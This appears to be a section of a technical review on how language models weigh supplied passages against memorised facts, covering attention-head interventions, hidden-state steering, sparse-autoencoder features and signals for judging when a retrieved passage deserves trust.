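Across all 4,329 prompts, the share of true answers rose from 50% to 64%. The intervention removed nearly 2,000 false answers, but in about 70% of those cases the model gave a word that was neither the false answer nor the true one. With the original wording, only about 200 of the 6,098 prompts ended up with neither answer. A strength of 5 may be too high for the question format, where copying is weaker even before the intervention.

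The advantage of asking a question may also be smaller in larger models. The new format lowered the false word's final score by about 20% in GPT-2 small, but by less than 10% in Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

### When the name contains the answer

Many of the original prompts contain a clue to the answer. For example, a model asked who makes the "Honda Aviator" or "Microsoft Office 2007" can find the answer in the product's name. Campregher and colleagues found that such prompts make up 62.3% of the GPT-2 set.

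With the heads strengthened (α = 10), GPT-2 small gave the true answer to 71% of the prompts with a clue and 23% of those without, where another 45% of the answers were neither the true nor the false word. Much of what looked like recall was therefore probably another kind of copying, because once the heads had suppressed the false company's name, the model could take the right one from the product's name.

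Fewer of the prompts in Pythia's set contain clues (28.6%). On the prompts without clues, strengthening the heads raised the share of true answers from about 30% to about 40%. That is a real improvement where the model has to rely on parametric memory, but it is half the 20-point gain in the original result.

Dotsinski and colleagues found the same problem when they sorted the GPT-2 prompts by subject. Over half fell under "Autos and Vehicles" or "Computers and Electronics", and nearly all of those ask which company makes a product. With the heads strengthened, true answers outnumbered false ones only in these two categories and in "Internet and Telecom". The effect was even weaker on MQuAKE, a second source of facts with more questions about entertainment, sport and law, though only 228 of its prompts remained after filtering.

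The influential heads also vary with the kind of answer. Campregher and colleagues found that head 5 in layer 24 of Pythia favours the false word when the answer is a place and the true word when the answer is a language. Its average effect over the whole set is close to zero, so a search that ranks heads by average effect would miss it, even though its effect on individual prompts is large.

### Heads from capital cities on other subjects

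Jin and colleagues make a much more optimistic claim for PH3, that it works across models, relations and formats. The claim about models means that the procedure succeeded in eight models when the researchers searched for heads separately in each one, not that heads found in one model work in another.

For relations, they did reuse the same heads, selecting them on questions about capital cities and removing them on questions about official languages, countries and continents. The table shows how often, in percent, three of the models gave the memory answer before and after heads were removed to favour memory.

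| Model | Capitals | Official languages | Countries | Continents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 59.2 → 97.9 | 42.2 → 74.4 | 37.2 → 50.9 | 41.5 → 53.1 |
| GPT-J | 37.5 → 93.3 | 41.5 → 63.3 | 54.0 → 58.9 | 43.2 → 75.1 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 46.3 → 98.1 | 18.8 → 73.7 | 52.9 → 76.9 | 30.9 → 90.5 |

Every figure improved, so the heads are not specific to capitals. But the average gain was 28 points on the other relations, compared with 49 on capitals, and all four relations are about geography. Jin and colleagues describe the heads as universal, but the results in this table are too narrow to establish that. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick found a head using capital cities, and it did not generalize well when they tested it on a wider range of facts.

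Li and colleagues tested PH3 on more distant subjects. They report that heads found with questions about capital cities also work for official languages but not for company headquarters. In their figures, however, the headquarters result depends on the passage. After a false paragraph, LLaMA2-7B with PH3 answered 84.0% of the language questions correctly but only 12.1% of the headquarters questions. After a single false sentence, it answered 74.0% of the headquarters questions correctly, up from 1.1% without PH3 and nearly the 75.2% it scored with no passage. Gemma-2b with PH3 reached only 22.4% on headquarters after a false sentence.

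PH3's transfer from single sentences to longer text depends heavily on how convincing the text is. PH3 still worked when Jin and colleagues had a language model rewrite their one-sentence contexts as short documents, but those documents were not very persuasive. LLaMA2-7B ignored them and gave the answer from memory 95.5% of the time without any intervention. After the false paragraphs that Li and colleagues used, the same model named the right capital 0% of the time.

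JuICE did better with heads selected using questions about capital cities, raising LLaMA2-7B to 73.6% on questions about company headquarters asked after a false paragraph. So heads found with questions about one subject can be useful for another, at least with JuICE's stricter selection.

Zheng and Shi reach a similar conclusion for true but irrelevant sentences. Earlier work had argued that each relation largely has its own set of heads for distraction by such sentences. Zheng and Shi searched for heads using one relation, then tested them on that relation, related ones and unrelated ones. They found that the separate sets share a component, which an operator can reuse across relations.

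Heads shared across cases may only partly control which answer a model gives. Pham and colleagues looked for such heads in their study of contradictions within parametric memory. For each of 1,000 conflicts, they listed the heads that contributed most to either answer, then kept those that appeared in at least half of the lists. In Qwen3-4B, 24 heads qualified. Patching them switched the model's answer in 14.2% of the real-world conflicts, while patching 30 heads chosen separately for each conflict switched it in 35.4%. In GPT-2 XL the figures were 2.8% and 47.8%, although only five shared heads qualified. A control for context reliance would have the same problem if the best heads differ from one fact to the next.

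### Why the result shrinks in Llama 3.1

Dotsinski and colleagues repeated the original procedure with Llama 3.1 8B, a model from 2024. Using the logit lens, they found one head that strongly promoted the false word, while support for the true word was spread over many heads. They turned off that one head and, separately, strengthened the two heads that most promoted the true word. Either change had a mild effect, raising true answers from 15% to 22%.

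One explanation is that larger models spread the function over more heads, so changing one or two has little effect. Zheng and Shi's results support this, since they had to turn off 40 to 80 heads in the same model to cancel the effect of a distracting sentence. But size can't be the whole reason, because three heads were enough to make a clear difference in Pythia 6.9B, which is nearly as large. Pham and colleagues compared four models and found that the smaller two, GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B, kept improving until about 5% of the heads had been patched, while the effect in OPT-2.7B and Qwen3-4B levelled off at around 2%. How widely the function is spread across heads seems to depend more on the particular model than on its size.

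It's also possible that the important heads exist but the search missed them. The logit lens captures only what a head adds directly to the final scores, not its effects through later layers. Dotsinski and colleagues cite research suggesting that the logit lens is less reliable in larger models, and their results for Llama look strange. They saw practically no effect on either answer in the first 15 layers, and about half of the final scores appeared only in the last layer.

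Results from a closely related model are good evidence for this explanation. PH3 and the one-run version of JuICE, which both choose heads by intervening on them, greatly raised LLaMA3-8B's accuracy after a false sentence. Those prompts were simpler and did not begin with "Redefine", and both methods change more than two heads. Still, it would be surprising if Llama 3 had such influential heads and Llama 3.1 did not.

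The third possible explanation, the skewed dataset, explains much of the high figure for GPT-2 small, because clues in the product names account for most of the true answers. But it doesn't explain the drop in Llama, whose prompts came from the same pool, so the clues should have helped that model too.

The most likely explanation is therefore that the original dataset made the control look stronger than it was in GPT-2 small, and that in Llama 3.1 the researchers changed too few heads and chose them with an unsuitable method. A better search could fix the problem in Llama 3.1, but it would not remove the dependence on wording and subject, which both teams found in models where the search had worked.

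### Stricter tests and newer kinds of model

Reusing the same heads on new prompts is a fairly lenient test of transfer. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) applies a stricter test by checking whether a head's output in one prompt can carry a behaviour into another. In eight cases, restoring the contribution of selected heads within the same prompt had shown that the model needed it while reading that prompt. Inserting the contribution from a different prompt failed in all eight. It had no effect, had the opposite effect, or produced changes similar to those in the control runs.

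The cases include maths and digit tasks, so they are only indirect evidence about knowledge conflicts. Kahardipraja and colleagues also provide a clear counterexample. They made a model answer a question that was missing from its prompt by inserting the outputs of 40 heads from another prompt. Still, the cases are a good reason not to infer a head's general role from experiments on a single prompt, since a head that is necessary in one setting may not work as a control in another.

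Another limit is that Ortu and colleagues, the two Amsterdam teams, and Li and colleagues tested only base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. Dotsinski and colleagues are wary of extending their conclusions beyond these models, because further training teaches a model to treat a user's text differently from its own output. The results of Kahardipraja and colleagues suggest that the basic division between heads survives that training, but they don't show whether a set of heads found on one subject also works on others in instruction-trained models.

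None of these studies tested a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many FFNs, or a model that reasons at length before it answers. Long reasoning could make a difference because the model would also read its own earlier text along with the passage. If that text repeats a false claim from the passage, heads that suppress copying would have to suppress several copies of the claim, and the strength that works for one copy might not work for all of them.

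## Steering along a single direction in the hidden state

Controls that act on attention heads depend on choosing the right heads, which can vary with the wording, the subject and the model. But all heads write into the same hidden state. If the hidden state at some layer records whether the answer will come from the supplied context or from parametric memory, an operator could change that record instead of intervening on heads. Minder and colleagues found that in Llama 3.1 8B, changing the hidden state along one direction at one layer is often enough to switch the answer from one source to the other.

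### The paired task and pair accuracy

A knowledge conflict doesn't by itself determine which answer is right, so Minder and colleagues added an instruction to each one. In one example, a paragraph describes Bamako as the capital of Lima, and the prompt ends with "Bamako, the capital of". The right answer is "Lima" if the instruction is "Only consider the context in answering the query", and "Mali" if it is "Ignore the context in answering the query". The paragraphs come from Fakepedia, a collection of convincing texts that a language model wrote around false facts.

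Pair accuracy counts a pair as correct only if both answers are right, so it can be well below ordinary accuracy. Suppose a model is tested on ten pairs and gets nine answers right when it should follow the passage and eight right when it should ignore the passage. Its ordinary accuracy is 17 out of 20, or 85%. If its one failure to follow the passage is in the same pair as a failure to ignore it, eight pairs are correct and pair accuracy is 80%. If all three failures are in different pairs, seven pairs are correct and pair accuracy is 70%.

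The researchers fine-tuned the instruction-following version of Llama 3.1 8B on 2,048 examples of this task, after which it reached a pair accuracy of 95% with the written instructions. They searched for the direction in this model because it performs the task well, and a model that often fails may not clearly distinguish the two cases.

### Finding the layer

The researchers next looked for where in the model the instruction takes effect. They patched attention outputs from one prompt into a second prompt with the opposite instruction. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, which gives more than four billion possible sets of layers to patch, so they used a shortcut to choose which ones to patch.

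1. Patch the lowest layer, then the lowest two, and so on, until the first prompt's answer reaches a probability of 0.88 somewhere inside the model. To read this probability at a middle layer, the researchers used a technique in which the model itself translates a hidden state into words.
2. Remove layers from the bottom of the patched range for as long as the answer stays that probable.
3. If later layers suppress the answer again, patch those as well, until it leads the other answer by 0.3 at the output.

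Patching layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer in both directions. These layers seem to supply the choice of which answer to use rather than the answer itself, because after the patch the passage's answer remained improbable until layer 24. When the researchers repeated the search with prompts that shared an instruction but had different answers, they could not transfer either answer without patching layer 24. They suggest that the hidden state records the choice by layer 16 and that later layers retrieve the matching answer.

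### Learning the direction and setting its value

The hidden state h in this model is a list of 4,096 numbers. A direction is a list u of the same size, scaled to have length 1. The product uᵀh is a single number that measures how far h extends along u. With the matrix P = uuᵀ, h splits into two parts:

- Ph = (uᵀh)u, the part along u
- (I − P)h, everything else, where I is the identity matrix.

To find a useful u, Minder and colleagues ran the model on two prompts with opposite instructions and swapped only the part along u. If h_s comes from the source prompt and h_t from the target prompt, the new hidden state is

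h̃ = (I − P)h_t + Ph_s.

They kept the model's weights fixed and adjusted u to maximise the probability of the source prompt's answer in the target run. Since the prompts differ only in their instruction, this training favours a direction that carries the instruction's effect.

Once u is known, the second prompt is unnecessary. The operator deletes the instruction and sets the value along u by hand:

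h̃ = (I − P)h + c·u.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers applied this at layer 16, with c = 6 for context and c = −6 for memory. They chose both values on a validation set.

The formula is the same as adding (c − uᵀh)u to the hidden state, so the size of the change depends on the starting value of uᵀh. If c is 6, the operation adds 4u when uᵀh is 2 and 11u when uᵀh is −5, and uᵀh becomes 6 in both cases. Ordinary steering adds the same vector every time, so prompts that start at different values end at different values.

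### Results in Llama 3.1

In the fine-tuned model, steering achieved a pair accuracy of 83%, compared with 95% for the written instruction. That is high for a change to one of 4,096 dimensions in one layer, but an operator who has already fine-tuned the model gets better control by writing a sentence. Steering needs no wording, however, whereas a written instruction has to take a familiar form. A model fine-tuned on instructions written as sentences struggled when the prompt used "Context weight: 0" or "Context weight: 1" instead.

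The same direction and values also worked in the ordinary instruction-following model, which had no training on the task. Without any examples in the prompt, steering achieved a pair accuracy of 73%, well above what written instructions achieved in that model. This is the most useful result in practice because it requires no change to the deployed model. But the model still got at least one answer wrong in more than a quarter of the pairs.

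In the base model, steering without examples achieved 0%. The researchers attribute this to the model's lack of instruction training, not to the direction. Their explanation is plausible, because with ten solved examples in the prompt, steering worked in the base model and reached a higher pair accuracy than in the fine-tuned model.

These transfers are all within one model family, Llama 3.1 8B, whose versions share most of their training and so have similarly organised hidden states. Steering was relatively ineffective in a base model that the researchers had fine-tuned separately, and they suspect its weights had moved furthest from those of the model in which they learned u.

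For other model families they used the same procedure, but had to fine-tune a new model and then learn a new direction. In Mistral 7B, the values were −5 for context and 5 for memory. In Gemma 2 9B, they were 150 and −100. The opposite sign in Mistral doesn't matter, since u and −u define the same P, and the larger numbers in Gemma reflect a different scale.

### When the answer requires reasoning

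Both fine-tuning and steering worked better when the model could copy its answer from the passage. In the arithmetic task, the prompt might redefine a number, as in "5 = 9", and then ask for (5 + 1)/2. The remembered answer is 3, while the answer based on the context is 5. The models generally followed the context better when it stated the result of the whole expression than when it changed only a step.

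Steering still matched or exceeded the written instruction on arithmetic and on questions that need two facts. The weakness may therefore lie in the models' ability to reason from a strange premise, which no change to the direction would fix. The weakness seriously limits grounding either way, because a document often contains the premises of an answer but not the answer.

The experiments show little about side effects. The prompts asked for one-word answers, which are too short to reveal a loss of fluency, and Minder and colleagues leave the direction's influence on other behaviour to future work.

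### Steering whole sentences towards the passage

The *ContextFocus* method (Anand, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) only increases a model's reliance on context. The researchers ran the model on 1,501 questions from NQ-Swap, once with an instruction, the passage and the question, and once with the question alone. They used the average difference between the last-token hidden states as the steering vector. The method adds twice this vector to the hidden state at one middle layer for every token the model generates. They also measured fluency and compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning.

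The test set, ConFiQA, contains questions with one false fact and questions that require several steps of reasoning. The prompting baseline presents the passage as someone's opinion ("Bob said...") and asks the question "in Bob's opinion". The fine-tuning baseline, ContextDPO, trains the model to prefer answers that agree with the passage. The table shows the percentage of questions for which Llama 3.1 8B gave the passage's answer.

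| Method | One step | Several steps, one false fact | Several steps, several false facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 35.3 | 30.2 | 12.5 |
| Opinion prompt | 70.4 | 36.9 | 30.0 |
| ContextFocus | 70.9 | 54.5 | 53.3 |
| ContextFocus and prompt | 77.5 | 48.9 | 48.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 58.4 | 57.5 | 46.3 |
| Fine-tuning and prompt | 81.1 | 59.8 | 59.1 |

Rewriting the prompt worked as well as steering on one-step questions. Steering did much better on the harder questions, but adding the rewritten prompt to it lowered its score by about five points. Anand and colleagues describe the two methods as complementary, but in this model that holds only for the one-step questions. Fine-tuning combined with the rewritten prompt scored highest in all three columns, both in this model and in Mistral 7B.

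ContextFocus also worked in Llama 3.1 70B, where it raised the score on one-step questions from 47.3% to 65.9%. The prompt alone raised it to 64.0%, and the two together raised it to 74.7%. On questions with several steps, adding steering to the prompt raised the score by less than three points.

The vector's strength matters a great deal. Anand and colleagues varied its multiplier on 1,000 questions and counted the outputs with noticeable repetition.

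| Multiplier | Passage's answer given (%) | Outputs with repetition (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.1 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 60.3 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 70.8 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 57.3 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 24.3 | 52.9 |

At a multiplier of 3, one answer about a prophecy in Harry Potter deteriorated into "mother's mother's mother's", and another stopped in the middle of a name. At 2, the text stayed fluent, but Llama's answers averaged 16 tokens, compared with 31 without steering. Some of the missing text was useful. When a passage named Irish as the official language of France, the unsteered answer included the correction that it is French, while the steered answer only repeated the false claim.

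Steering may also help a model abstain. When asked about a prophecy that the supplied passage didn't mention, the steered model replied that the text contained no prophecy, while the unsteered model answered from memory. This is a single example, and the main experiments always supplied a passage that contained the answer. They also didn't test whether the vector affects tasks other than question answering.

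### Steering with sparse-autoencoder features

A vector obtained by averaging and subtracting may contain more than the choice of source, such as the tone or length of an answer. SpARE, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2025, is designed to select only the relevant parts with a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network trained to convert a hidden state into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and to rebuild the hidden state from that list. Each entry in the list is a feature with its own direction in the hidden state, and ideally stands for a single concept.

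SpARE ranks features by how closely their activity is associated with following the passage, then steers with the top-ranked ones. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* that this selects too many features. Good results can require more than 50 in a single layer. When they tested the features one at a time in two layers of Gemma 2 9B, some worked better alone than the whole set together.

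The likely reason is that a feature can be active whenever the model follows its passage without contributing to that behaviour. Zhang and colleagues therefore strengthened each feature in turn and recorded which others became more active in the same layer and later ones. They kept features that many others activate, then removed any from layers after the one where steering was most effective. This left eight features in Gemma.

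They tested the methods on NQ-Swap and MacNoise, another set of questions with altered passages. They used only cases where the model had given the original answer despite the passage, so scores without steering were close to zero. Averaged over three models and both sets, the models gave the passage's answer in 57% of cases with SpARE and 67% with the smaller set of features. The paper's headline gain of 18% is this ten-point difference relative to SpARE's score. More than half of the difference comes from Gemma on MacNoise, where SpARE steered in poorly chosen layers.

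The side effects differed more consistently. On questions without a conflict, where the unsteered models scored almost 100%, average accuracy fell to 85% with SpARE and to 97% with the smaller set. The results therefore support steering with fewer features more as a way to limit side effects than as a way to increase control.

Prompting was a weak baseline here, as a prompt with solved examples produced the passage's answer in only 14% of these cases. The comparison did not include fine-tuning. The method also requires good sparse autoencoders for several neighbouring layers, and Zhang and colleagues found no satisfactory ones for models with 70 billion parameters or more.

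### Why copying is easier to induce than recall

In *To Copy or Not to Copy*, Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) found that one source was clearly easier to select than the other in three models with one or two billion parameters. Minder and colleagues use the same size of change for both sources in Llama, which might suggest that the two are equally easy to select.

The steering vector is computed from pairs of passages that contain the same false answer. One passage connects that answer to the question, as in a sentence that places Elkhorn Ridge, which is in Antarctica, in the Americas. The other only mentions it, as in a sentence about the Americas as a source of heirloom seeds. The vector is the average hidden state for the irrelevant passages minus the average for the relevant ones, taken over 27 kinds of relation. Adding it should make the model treat a passage as irrelevant and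 answer from memory, and subtracting it should make the model copy the passage's answer.

Inducing copying required a strength of 3 and worked whether the researchers changed the hidden state at the question's subject, at the false answer or at the last token. It barely affected fluency, which they measured by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less probable to a language model. Restoring recall required a strength of 30, sharply raised perplexity and worked only at the false answer in the passage. The change there disrupted the model's attention to the false answer, and attention to the subject increased in later layers.

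Steering at the other two positions made the model copy much less, but it did not bring back the remembered answer. This is the most important result for a control. Reducing support for "Americas" doesn't by itself increase support for "Antarctica", so the model can produce some other word. Strengthening the two heads in GPT-2 small had a similar result when the prompt ended in a question, with many answers matching neither the passage nor the fact. A test that counts only how often a model repeats false text would score such a change as a success.

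"Easier" here refers to the steering strength required, not the share of successful cases. In Gemma 2 2B, at the best layer and the strengths above, steering towards memory produced the right answer to 66% of questions from PopQA, a set of factual questions, while steering towards copying produced the passage's word in 34%. The recall test also used a sentence that directly stated a false answer, while the copying test used a vague one like "Official logs include the Dublin entry", from which a well-grounded model shouldn't take an answer.

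The prompt may also explain part of the asymmetry. Farahani and colleagues told the models to copy the exact answer from the context if there was one and to use their own knowledge only if there wasn't, so steering towards memory worked against the instruction. They acknowledge that this may have affected their results. They compared the steered models only with unsteered ones, and didn't test a different instruction or fine-tuning instead of steering.

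Their finding about positions also does not hold in every setting. Minder and colleagues restored remembered answers by changing the hidden state only at the last token, using a larger model and a direction trained for that purpose. A failure at the last token may therefore be specific to a particular vector or to small models.

At a steering strength of 100, the generated text collapsed even though accuracy scores often stayed high. A steering study that reports only whether the expected word appears could therefore miss that the rest of the output is unusable.

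### A claim of one direction for many kinds of conflict

Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026) make the broadest claim so far. In *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, they report that one direction works across different kinds of conflict and also helps with tasks that involve no direct conflict. To find it, they take the average hidden state for questions alone and subtract the average for the same questions preceded by a false passage. They compute both averages at the last token, in the layer where the two differ most in angle. Adding a multiple of this vector makes the model favour its memory, and subtracting it makes the model favour the context.

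They repeated the procedure in four models and tested each vector on new NQ-Swap questions. The table shows the percentage of answers from the desired source, before and after steering.

| Model | Towards memory | Towards context |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.7 → 56.8 | 49.4 → 55.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 46.5 → 54.6 | 36.7 → 56.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 32.8 → 80.9 | 52.6 → 65.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 42.2 → 59.0 | 45.8 → 60.2 |

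Every figure improved, but in most columns the model still gave the desired answer in little more than half of the cases. The figures are separate averages for the two directions, so pair accuracy would be no higher than the lower of the two.

Lou and colleagues ran the earlier methods on the same questions. In Llama, Minder and colleagues' direction raised memory answers to 53.5% but raised context answers by only three points, to 52.3%, a much weaker result than its 73% pair accuracy on Fakepedia. SpARE steered Llama towards memory (58.7%) and Gemma towards context (68.3%) better than the new direction did, so the new method's advantage is its simplicity more than its strength. The paper also swaps the attributions of PH3 and JuICE, which is a reason to treat its comparisons with some caution.

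To test transfer, the researchers applied the vector and strengths chosen for Llama on NQ-Swap to other sets of conflicts. How well the direction transferred varied widely between sets. On the false statements from the JuICE experiments, the share of memory answers rose from 15.8% to 83.9%. On CounterFact, a collection of altered facts about matters such as citizenship and occupation, the share of memory answers rose only from 35.7% to 38.9%, and the share of context answers from 60.0% to 60.7%.

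On the more realistic tasks, steering towards the supplied text raised scores. The largest gains came on RGB, a test with deliberately false retrieved documents, where Llama's score rose from 62% to 82%. On CRAG, which uses real retrieved passages that may be long, outdated or only partly relevant, all four models gained 1 to 2.5 points. Llama gained about two points on LongMemEval, which asks about earlier parts of long conversations, and less than half a point on FollowBench, which tests how well models follow complex instructions. Qwen gained much more on another set of conversations, from 28.2% to 45.4%.

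These improvements are consistent with a shared direction for using supplied text, but most are too small to establish one. The large gain on RGB would be expected from a control that makes a model repeat its passage. The small gains on CRAG suggest that getting a model to use the passage over its memory is rarely the main difficulty with real documents.

It is also doubtful that the direction specifically represents a conflict. Lou and colleagues built two more vectors, one from passages that agreed with the remembered answer and one from irrelevant passages. Both had a cosine similarity of about 0.88 to 0.90 with the original, where 1 means the same direction. In one test on the JuICE statements, the original vector raised the share of memory answers from 15.9% to 86.5%, and the other two raised it to 72.6% and 74.0%. Much of the effect may therefore come from a general difference between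 a question with text before it and a question alone.

Lou and colleagues also measured how steering affects accuracy when nothing contradicts the model's memory. They used four sets of questions that Llama answered perfectly without steering. Steering towards context lowered accuracy to between 86% and 92%, and steering towards memory lowered it to between 81% and 98%. The second result is more surprising because the remembered answers were correct. If the vector changed only the choice of source, steering towards memory should not have lowered accuracy, so the vector must also disturb recall or the wording of the answer.

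The main comparisons don't include a prompt that names the preferred source or a fine-tuned model, so they don't show that steering is better than the simpler options. Because of the losses on ordinary questions, an operator also can't safely leave the control on all the time and would need a way to choose the setting for each question.

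## Deciding when a passage deserves trust

A control over context reliance is useful only if the operator knows which way to set it. When Anand and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B to rely on a passage that gave the United Kingdom's currency as the Swedish krona, the model repeated the error, which it had not done without steering. If the country had changed its currency after the model was trained, the steered answer would have been correct. An operator therefore needs a way to tell whether the passage is right and a rule for setting the control for each question.

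### How good the signal has to be

A simple calculation illustrates the trade-off. Consider only knowledge conflicts, and let q be the share in which the passage is right. A model that always follows the passage scores q. Now suppose that the model switches to parametric memory whenever a warning signal fires, where

- f is the false-alarm rate, the share of right passages that set off the warning
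- t is the detection rate, the share of wrong passages that set it off
- m is the accuracy of memory when the passage is wrong.

The model is right if the passage is right and no warning fires, or if the passage is wrong, the warning fires and memory has the right answer. Its score is

q(1 − f) + (1 − q)tm.

Compared with always following, the warning loses qf and gains (1 − q)tm. It helps only if

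tm / f > q / (1 − q).

If q = 0.9, t = 0.6 and m = 1, always following the passage scores 0.90. Using the signal with f = 0.05 scores 0.855 + 0.06 = 0.915, which is slightly better. With f = 0.10, the score is 0.81 + 0.06 = 0.87, which is worse. In this case, a signal that detects 60% of the wrong passages does harm if it also flags one right passage in ten. The break-even false-alarm rate is about 6.7%.

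Setting the control somewhere in the middle doesn't avoid the problem. If the model follows the passage with the same probability p on every question, it scores

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)m.

This is a weighted average of q, the score for always following the passage, and (1 − q)m, the score for always using memory. It can't exceed the larger of the two. In the example, p = 0.8 gives 0.74.

These numbers are illustrative, not measured. The calculation assumes that at most one source is right, that the model reproduces the chosen source's answer accurately, that all errors are equally serious and that the model always gives exactly one answer. The argument about fixed settings also assumes that p is the same for every question. But a steering vector of constant strength may override weakly stored facts more easily than firmly stored ones, in which case it already works as a crude signal.

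The condition becomes much harder to meet as q rises. At q = 0.5, it is tm > f, which most useful signals meet. At q = 0.99, tm has to be 99 times as large as f. Because q is measured only over conflicts between the passage and the model's memory, it also depends on the model. Suppose a collection's passages are right 99% of the time, the model's memory is right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. The passage is right in only about 83% of the conflicts, and a better memory would lower that share further.

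### The model's confidence in its own answer

*To Trust or Not to Trust?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses the term situated faithfulness for a model's ability to answer questions correctly both when the passage is right and when it is wrong. The paper measures this by averaging the model's accuracy with right passages and its accuracy with wrong ones. Accuracy with wrong passages can't normally exceed the model's accuracy without a passage, so a model that always chose correctly between the passage and its own knowledge would still score below 100%.

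Researchers tested several ways of choosing between a model's own answer and a passage's answer on six sets of questions. One rule keeps the model's answer if the model gives it a high enough probability without seeing the passage, and otherwise takes the passage's answer. Another uses the model's judgment of whether the passage is correct. They also tried prompts that leave the decision to the model, either simply warning it that the passage may be wrong or having it compare the two answers step by step.

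The table shows GPT-4o mini's average accuracy in percent. The last column reweights the results for a collection in which 90% of the passages are right.

| Method | Right passages | Wrong passages | Half right | 90% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 93.3 | 10.1 | 51.7 | 85.0 |
| Model checks the passage | 87.4 | 39.6 | 63.5 | 82.6 |
| Confidence rule | 81.4 | 52.5 | 66.9 | 78.5 |
| Warning in the prompt | 91.6 | 46.2 | 68.9 | 87.1 |
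| Step-by-step comparison | 87.1 | 51.9 | 69.5 | 83.5 |

When half the passages are right, every method beats the plain prompt by at least 11 points. When 90% are right, only the simple warning still beats it, by two points. The confidence rule scores 6.5 points below the plain prompt because it rejects too many right passages. These figures don't fit the formula exactly because they include questions on which memory and passage agree, but wrongly rejecting passages has the same effect.

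GPT-4o mini is an old model, and newer models' confidence may be a better guide to whether their answers are correct. But even a better model can be confident in an answer that has become outdated since training. Supplying newer information is one of the main purposes of RAG, so false alarms would be concentrated on some of the passages that matter most. On FreshQA, which includes time-sensitive questions, the confidence rule lowered accuracy from 96.3% to 83.6% when the passage was correct.

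Calibrating the confidence scores, so that answers with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time, doesn't necessarily help either. Huang and colleagues describe a model that is right on half of the questions and gives every answer 50% confidence. It is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are useless for deciding which answers to keep. In their experiments with Llama-3-8B, better calibration did not always lead to better choices.

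### When certainty doesn't affect the answer

An added rule would be less necessary if models resisted passages that contradicted their most firmly stored facts. To test this, Jeripity Venkata sorted 450 questions into three equal groups by how often people view the subject's Wikipedia page, a rough measure of how often the fact appeared in the training data. Each question came with a false sentence. In one condition, the prompt contained only that sentence and the question. In another, the conversation already contained the model's own answer, and the false sentence followed as a new source that contradicted it.

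The table shows how often, in percent, the models gave the false answer in the least-viewed and most-viewed groups.

| Model | Sentence alone, obscure | Sentence alone, well known | After own answer, obscure | After own answer, well known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 | 98.7 | 95.3 | 71.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3 | 98.7 | 94.6 | 71.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7 | 97.3 | 96.0 | 94.5 |
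| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3 | 94.0 | 64.4 | 43.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7 | 72.0 | 84.6 | 53.8 |

When the false sentence stood alone, four of the five models followed it at least 94% of the time in every group. The fifth, Llama, followed it much less often on well-known subjects. Once the conversation contained the model's own answer, certainty made a clear difference in every model except Gemini.

Jeripity Venkata concludes that studies of knowledge conflicts have mixed up three situations in which different factors most influence the answer. When a document stands alone, its quality matters most. When the model's own answer is also in the conversation, the result depends mainly on how well the model learned the fact in training. When the task specifies a source, that instruction outweighs both. The experiments never varied the quality of the false sentences, so they support the last two claims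 better than the claim about quality, which comes from comparing earlier studies.

Page views are also an imperfect measure of what a model knows, but a more direct check on GPT-5.5 gave a similar result. When the prompt reminded the model of its earlier answer, it followed the false sentence on 98.2% of the questions it had originally answered correctly and 98.3% of those it had answered wrongly.

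An operator should ask for the model's own answer before showing it the passage. This takes an extra call to the model, and Claude and GPT-5.5 still gave the false answer to about 71% of the questions on well-known subjects. The questions were mostly about stable facts, so the study doesn't show how often this step would make a model reject a correct update.

### Agreement among passages and the source

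Several passages that agree are better evidence than one if they are independent. If three independent passages are each right 80% of the time and only two answers are possible, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If all three copy the same web page, the majority is right only 80% of the time. Counting passages without checking where they came from can make a widely copied mistake look well supported, even when nobody has planted copies on purpose.

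A language model's memory can also bias how it judges agreement between passages. In earlier studies that Jeripity Venkata reviews, models given contradictory passages tended to choose the one that matched their memory. With 50 to 100 supporting passages, however, they gave the remembered answer in fewer than 3.6% of cases. If a model chooses a passage because it matches the model's memory, that choice shouldn't count as additional evidence for the passage.

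A passage's source tells the operator something about how likely the passage is to be right when it conflicts with the model's memory, even before the model reads it. Suppose that half of the conflicts involve a company manual that is right 95% of the time, half involve a forum that is right 20% of the time, and memory is right whenever the passage is wrong. Following the manual and ignoring the forum gives the correct answer in 87.5% of conflicts, compared with 57.5% for following both and 42.5% for ignoring both. The operator can do this without access to the model's internals, but needs an estimate of each source's reliability on the questions that produce conflicts.

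Models don't seem to make this adjustment unprompted. Huang and colleagues built one of their question sets from factual mistakes in real Reddit posts. GPT-4o mini answered 80.7% of these questions correctly without the posts, but only 12.5% when it was given the posts with a plain prompt. With the simple warning, it answered 79.0% correctly. The warning was much less effective against the false passages that a language model had written for TriviaQA, where accuracy reached only 48.0%. The Reddit mistakes may have been easier to recognise, but the comparison is uncertain because those questions were multiple choice.

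### Internal signs of conflict

A model's internal activity could reveal a conflict that is hard to see in the text. Gao, Zhang and colleagues, in *Beyond Black-Box Interventions*, report that the hidden states for conflicting and agreeing knowledge are linearly separable, so a weighted sum of their values can tell the two apart. *Parameters vs. Context* (2025) describes CK-PLUG, a method that uses the model's next-word probabilities instead. It measures how the passage changes their entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many words. CK-PLUG treats a rise in entropy as a sign of conflict and adjusts the probabilities of the affected words.

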